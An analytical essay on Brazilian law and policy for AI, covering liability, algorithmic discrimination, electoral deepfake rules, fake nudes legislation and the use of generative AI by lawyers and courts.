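Oliveira's argument for cars doesn't carry over easily to medicine. When a diagnostic system misses a tumour, the patient was already ill, unlike a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, so strict liability for every miss would make the hospital and the developer pay for some of the harm caused by the disease. The problem of proof is the same in both cases, though, and a court can deal with it separately. It could apply the Consumer Code's test of defect and require the developer, which has the test results, to show that the system was as accurate as doctors and patients had reason to expect.

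## Deepfakes, elections and AI in legal work

The argument about self-driving cars seems to rest on the moral idea that people who can't see inside a machine shouldn't bear the cost of what it does to them. Belotti, Oliveira and Veiga express this idea as a rule about who pays. The introduction to Cantarini and colleagues' collection places their chapter among the contributions written from inside the law, though the volume is about philosophy. A liability rule is much harder for companies to avoid than ethical principles are. In her preface to the collection, Paola Cantarini acknowledges the common complaint that AI ethics principles are abstract and unenforceable, so companies choose the ones that suit them.

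In *Inteligência Artificial e o Futuro da Democracia*, a set of teaching slides, Oliveira lists hiring, bank credit, health plans and immigration as areas where automated systems can discriminate. Oliveira asks how to avoid discriminatory machine learning but gives no method. One difficulty, according to the slides, is that after a while even the people who built a neural network struggle to explain its behaviour.

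However, a company can find discrimination without such an explanation. A bank can see from the results alone that its model rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same income and repayment record. Rejected applicants don't have those results, which is a good reason to make companies do the testing, as the AI bill would through impact assessments of high-risk systems.

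### Democracy

In her slides, Oliveira describes how politicians with large amounts of personal data can target messages at particular groups of voters. She cites Cambridge Analytica, which gained access to more than 50 million Facebook accounts. Bots, or automated accounts, also make fringe ideas look popular by liking and sharing them. According to Oliveira, 28 countries, including some democracies, had used "cyber troops" to manipulate opinion on social media, and the authoritarian governments were not the best organised.

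Oliveira also worries that people who spend their time online with others like themselves meet fewer opposing views and become less tolerant of them. As hostility grows, she fears, freedom gradually gives way to the demand for security.

The examples are better evidence of attempts at manipulation than of its effects. Two days before the 2017 French election, someone released thousands of emails that mixed true and false information about Emmanuel Macron, who won anyway. The slides also describe AI as built for one specific task, which no longer fits chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* cites research suggesting that conversations with chatbots can shift attitudes and may persuade voters. If so, Oliveira's concern about targeted messages has become more serious, because a chatbot can adapt its argument to each person.

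Oliveira ends the slides by suggesting, drawing on Jamie Bartlett and Kai-Fu Lee, that democracy may no longer help economies grow as it once did. AI gives an advantage to whoever has the most data, which favours monopolies. People might therefore accept less freedom and privacy in exchange for the wealth AI brings. Oliveira thinks this trade would eventually fail because, although AI can develop under an authoritarian government at first, frightened people stop taking risks, and science and technology prosper only in free environments.

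"Only" is too strong. China's AI industry has kept growing under an authoritarian government, and Oliveira says the country has a large advantage in data. The decline could still come, but a prediction with no date is hard to test. A question in Oliveira's slides offers a better argument: do people live for the economy, or is the economy a means to something else? If it is a means, freedom is worth keeping even when it costs money. *A inteligência artificial na divisão leste-oeste* ("Artificial intelligence in the East-West divide"), a journal article by Ruiz and Oliveira (2023), also covers the geopolitical side of the subject.

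Oliveira took a calmer tone in *This hot AI summer will impact Brazil's democracy*, a three-page article in *Nature Human Behaviour* written with Fabio Cozman and Veiga. They call for balance in the debate about AI and fake news and caution against preemptive regulation. The article came out in November 2023, while the Senate committee was holding hearings on the AI bill.

This warning is hard to reconcile with some of Oliveira's other statements. The following year, the title of Oliveira and Lima's column on fake nude images called for AI regulation. Oliveira also told Jornal da USP, the university's newspaper, that regulation would make the practices of companies and developers uniform. The statements are consistent if the warning was about timing, since fake nudes were already hurting people while much of the fear about AI and elections concerned the future. But timing doesn't fully resolve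 the conflict, because uniform practice is a reason to legislate early, before companies have built their systems in different ways.

Waiting for proof of harm also works badly in elections, because a court that punishes a candidate after the vote can't undo the days when voters believed a false recording.

### Election deepfakes

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges disputes. In February 2024 it adopted rules on AI in campaigns, before Congress had legislated on the subject. Franxin, Lima and Oliveira (2024) discussed the subject in *Deep fake e propaganda eleitoral 2024*, a column for the legal news site Migalhas.

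The rules require campaigns to disclose when they have used AI to make their advertising. Campaigns may not use fabricated or manipulated content to spread plainly false or misleading facts that could damage the election. A separate clause bans deepfakes, which the TSE defines very broadly. The ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person to help or harm a candidate, even if the person agreed. Candidates who break it can lose their registration or, if elected, their seat.

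The court amended its campaign rules again on 2 March 2026, after a public consultation. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation, notes that civil society groups had suggested one of the changes. Course slides from the electoral court of Mato Grosso (TRE-MT), *Direito eleitoral digital e provas digitais*, list both the 2024 and 2026 resolutions among the main rules in force.

In the first test, the 2024 municipal elections, AI proved less disruptive than many had feared, according to The Brazilian Report. International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity* also describes the use of generative AI in elections as limited. This supports the balance that Oliveira, Cozman and Veiga had asked for. The ban may still have been necessary, because it was in force during the campaign and may have deterred people.

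By 2026 the tools were cheaper and far more people were using them. A study by Cristina Tardáguila of fact-checks of AI-generated falsehoods, reported by Agência Brasil (2026), counted 427 cases in English, 198 in Spanish and 111 in Portuguese. Fact-checkers had already published 205 such checks by March 2026. The numbers depend partly on how many fact-checkers work in each language, so they are a poor measure of how much false content Brazilians saw. They also predate the October general election, and it is still unclear how well the courts enforced the ban in that election.

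One case from before the vote shows how hard the definition is to apply. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* describes "Dona Maria", an AI-generated character whose creator denies having made it for electoral purposes. The ban covers fictional people, so it could apply to Dona Maria if the videos were election propaganda. That is much less clear when an ordinary person posts political opinions through a character than when a campaign pays for an advertisement.

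The free-speech objection is strongest against the deepfake clause. The rules already prohibit manipulated content that spreads damaging falsehoods, so the clause mainly adds a ban on material that deceives nobody or that its subject has approved. A candidate who has lost the ability to speak could not campaign with a synthetic copy of their own voice. Satire is also at risk. Santano (2025), who studied the 2024 campaign with election observers from Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, initially hypothesised that AI would be used mainly for humour and satire. Maranhão's regional electoral court found no violation in a crude satirical deepfake that did not ask people to vote against anyone, clearly insult its target or spread a known falsehood, but comedians can't be sure that other courts would agree.

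Defenders of the deepfake ban can answer that it is simple to apply, because a judge only has to establish that a video is synthetic and helps or harms a candidate, while deciding whether it is false may take days of gathering evidence. Disclosure alone is a weak substitute, because someone who wants to deceive voters won't label the video. In IEA-RP's *Especialistas listam cuidados para o eleitor não ser enganado pela inteligência artificial*, a member of the Tech Law group warns that AI content is hard to identify even with the labels the TSE requires. The page announces an interview in which Oliveira and Evandro Ruiz discuss how voters can avoid being fooled.

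The two sides disagree about whether fabrication is wrong in itself or only when it deceives. The second view is more convincing for political speech, and it supports a narrower rule that allows obvious satire and labelled content made with the person's consent. Judges would rule somewhat more slowly under it, and speed matters most in the last days before a vote. A stricter rule for those days would address the delay better than a ban lasting the whole campaign.

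Tardáguila puts education first and compares media literacy to a vaccine that people need before they encounter a falsehood. She also says fact-checking projects support legislation that helps people recognise false content, so she does not present education as a substitute for law. Media literacy works slowly, and a voter who knows that deepfakes exist may start to doubt genuine recordings.

Some courts have gone further than judging complaints. Depieri and Meier, in *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*, describe a system under development at Pernambuco's electoral court that monitors X and Reddit for false claims about elections and sends out prepared corrections. They warn that it could clash with free speech, because political debate often has no single correct answer. The risk is small if the system corrects voting dates or explains how voting machines work, but much greater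 if it starts correcting opinions about the electoral court.

### Sexual deepfakes

Women candidates were the main targets of sexual deepfakes in the 2024 elections, according to The Brazilian Report, but the problem is much wider than politics. *Estudo exploratório de casos de fake nudes no Brasil* (Camêlo, 2024) examines two cases from 2023, one at a school in Rio de Janeiro and one involving an actress. Oliveira and Lima published their column on the subject the following year.

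The university catalogues the column under data protection as well as AI and nudity. Data protection law is useful here because a person's face is personal data, and someone who makes a fake nude uses it without permission. But the LGPD exempts people who handle data for purely private, non-commercial purposes, so it works better against a company that sells an app for undressing photos than against a teenager who uses the app at home.

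The free-speech argument is far weaker for fake nudes, which contribute almost nothing to public debate, than for election deepfakes. A label wouldn't repair the harm, because the victim is humiliated even when everyone knows the picture is false. The more serious objection to Oliveira and Lima's call for regulation is that Brazil already had laws against such images when they wrote, and it has since added others.

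| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| Child and Adolescent Statute, Article 241-C (2008) | Makes it a crime to alter an image so that a minor appears in a sexual scene |
| Penal Code, Article 216-B (2018) | Makes it a crime to edit a photo, video or audio recording to place someone in a nude or sexual scene |
| Law 15.123 (2025) | Raises by half the penalty for psychological violence against a woman if the offender used AI or similar technology to alter her image or voice |
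| Law 15.211 (2025, in force since March 2026) | Requires online services to remove and report child sexual abuse material, and to remove other content that violates children's rights after the victim notifies them |

In June 2025, the Supreme Federal Court also ruled that platforms can now be liable for much of the illegal content they leave up after a notice, even without a court order. It gave them stronger duties for the most serious material, including crimes against women.

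These rules mostly apply once someone has made the image. This is a particular weakness in schools, where the person responsible is often a classmate. In Brazil, people under 18 face educational measures rather than criminal penalties, and removing a picture from a platform doesn't delete the copies on other students' phones. The case for regulating AI is therefore strongest for the companies that build and sell the tools, because they can block such requests before an image exists.

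A federal working group, the Grupo de Trabalho sobre deepfakes, has proposed changes to Bill 2338/2023. Its recommendations include a legal definition of deepfakes, specific protection against "deepnudes" and a preliminary assessment for generative AI. The group also deals with racism, fraud and harm to children. A general definition is useful for labelling, but the prohibitions need to be separate, because consent can make a synthetic voice in an advertisement acceptable but not a sexual image of a child.

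### AI in legal work

*O Uso do ChatGPT e do Gemini no fazer jurídico* (Oliveira and Lima, 2024) covers the use of two general-purpose chatbots in legal work. Oliveira says in her slides that a system that detects patterns in data does not understand concepts, which is a reason for caution in this area. Current models handle legal concepts far better than that description suggests, but explanation still matters because Brazil's Constitution requires judges to give reasons for their decisions. A judge can't adopt a system's result as a reason without being able to say why the system reached it.

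The Rio de Janeiro bar association (OAB-RJ) lists more immediate dangers in its *Cartilha para o uso ético da IA na prática jurídica*. A chatbot can invent material that looks genuine, and a lawyer who pastes a client's documents into one may breach professional secrecy. The guide also warns against letting automated answers replace legal reasoning. Disclosing confidential information calls for a stricter rule than relying on an invented precedent, because a lawyer can check a precedent in minutes but can't undo a disclosure.

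Brazil's courts have a strong reason to use AI. They have about 79 million pending cases and received more than 15 million new ones in the first half of 2025, according to Depieri and Meier. In 2023, 62 of the country's 91 courts reported 140 AI projects, but 77 were still in planning or early development. By the end of that year, courts had abandoned over 65% of the projects on record.

A survey that Depieri and Meier cite found that 27% of judges and 31.4% of court staff had used generative AI at work. Among the judges who used it, 70.9% had used it to look for information on a subject, 64.5% to create text and 47.1% to summarise documents. Most relied on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, although the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts' administration, now offers them its own assistant, APOIA.

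The CNJ first issued rules on AI in 2020 and replaced them with Resolution 615 in 2025. Judges may use language models for support, but they must check the output and remain fully responsible for the decision. Each court classifies the risk of the tools it builds, and the resolution bans those with excessive risk. A national committee can change a classification if it publishes a technical report explaining why. This matters because a court that has spent money on a tool has an incentive to rate it as safe.

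Depieri and Meier doubt that judges will review everything. Their main example is Galileu, a system at the regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul, which reportedly drafted 1,954 decisions in April 2025, or about 108 per working day. At ten minutes per draft, review would take about 18 hours of judges' time a day, which is manageable for a court with many judges. The bigger problem is that a fluent draft can persuade a tired judge who would have reached a different result without it. Courts could test for this by giving the same case to some judges with a draft and to others without one.

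The state court of Ceará was developing a riskier tool, which would use a questionnaire and past cases to predict whether a woman who has suffered domestic violence will be attacked again. Depieri and Meier found no public information on its accuracy or on any measures against bias. If the police recorded fewer of the attacks in poor neighbourhoods, the system could underestimate the danger to women there. Oliveira's slides warn about this kind of discrimination, and human review may not catch it, because a judge looking at a single score would have no way to notice.

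People who suspect that a machine wrote their judgment have little way to prove it. In early 2025, a lawyer asked São Paulo's state court to annul a decision because ChatGPT had rated the chance that AI wrote some or all of it as "medium to large". The court rightly found the evidence insufficient, since a chatbot can't reliably recognise AI writing. Resolution 615 doesn't help such litigants much, because it lets judges decide whether to mention in a ruling that they used generative AI. If disclosure were compulsory, judges would have to add one sentence, and the losing side would know which parts of a decision to check.
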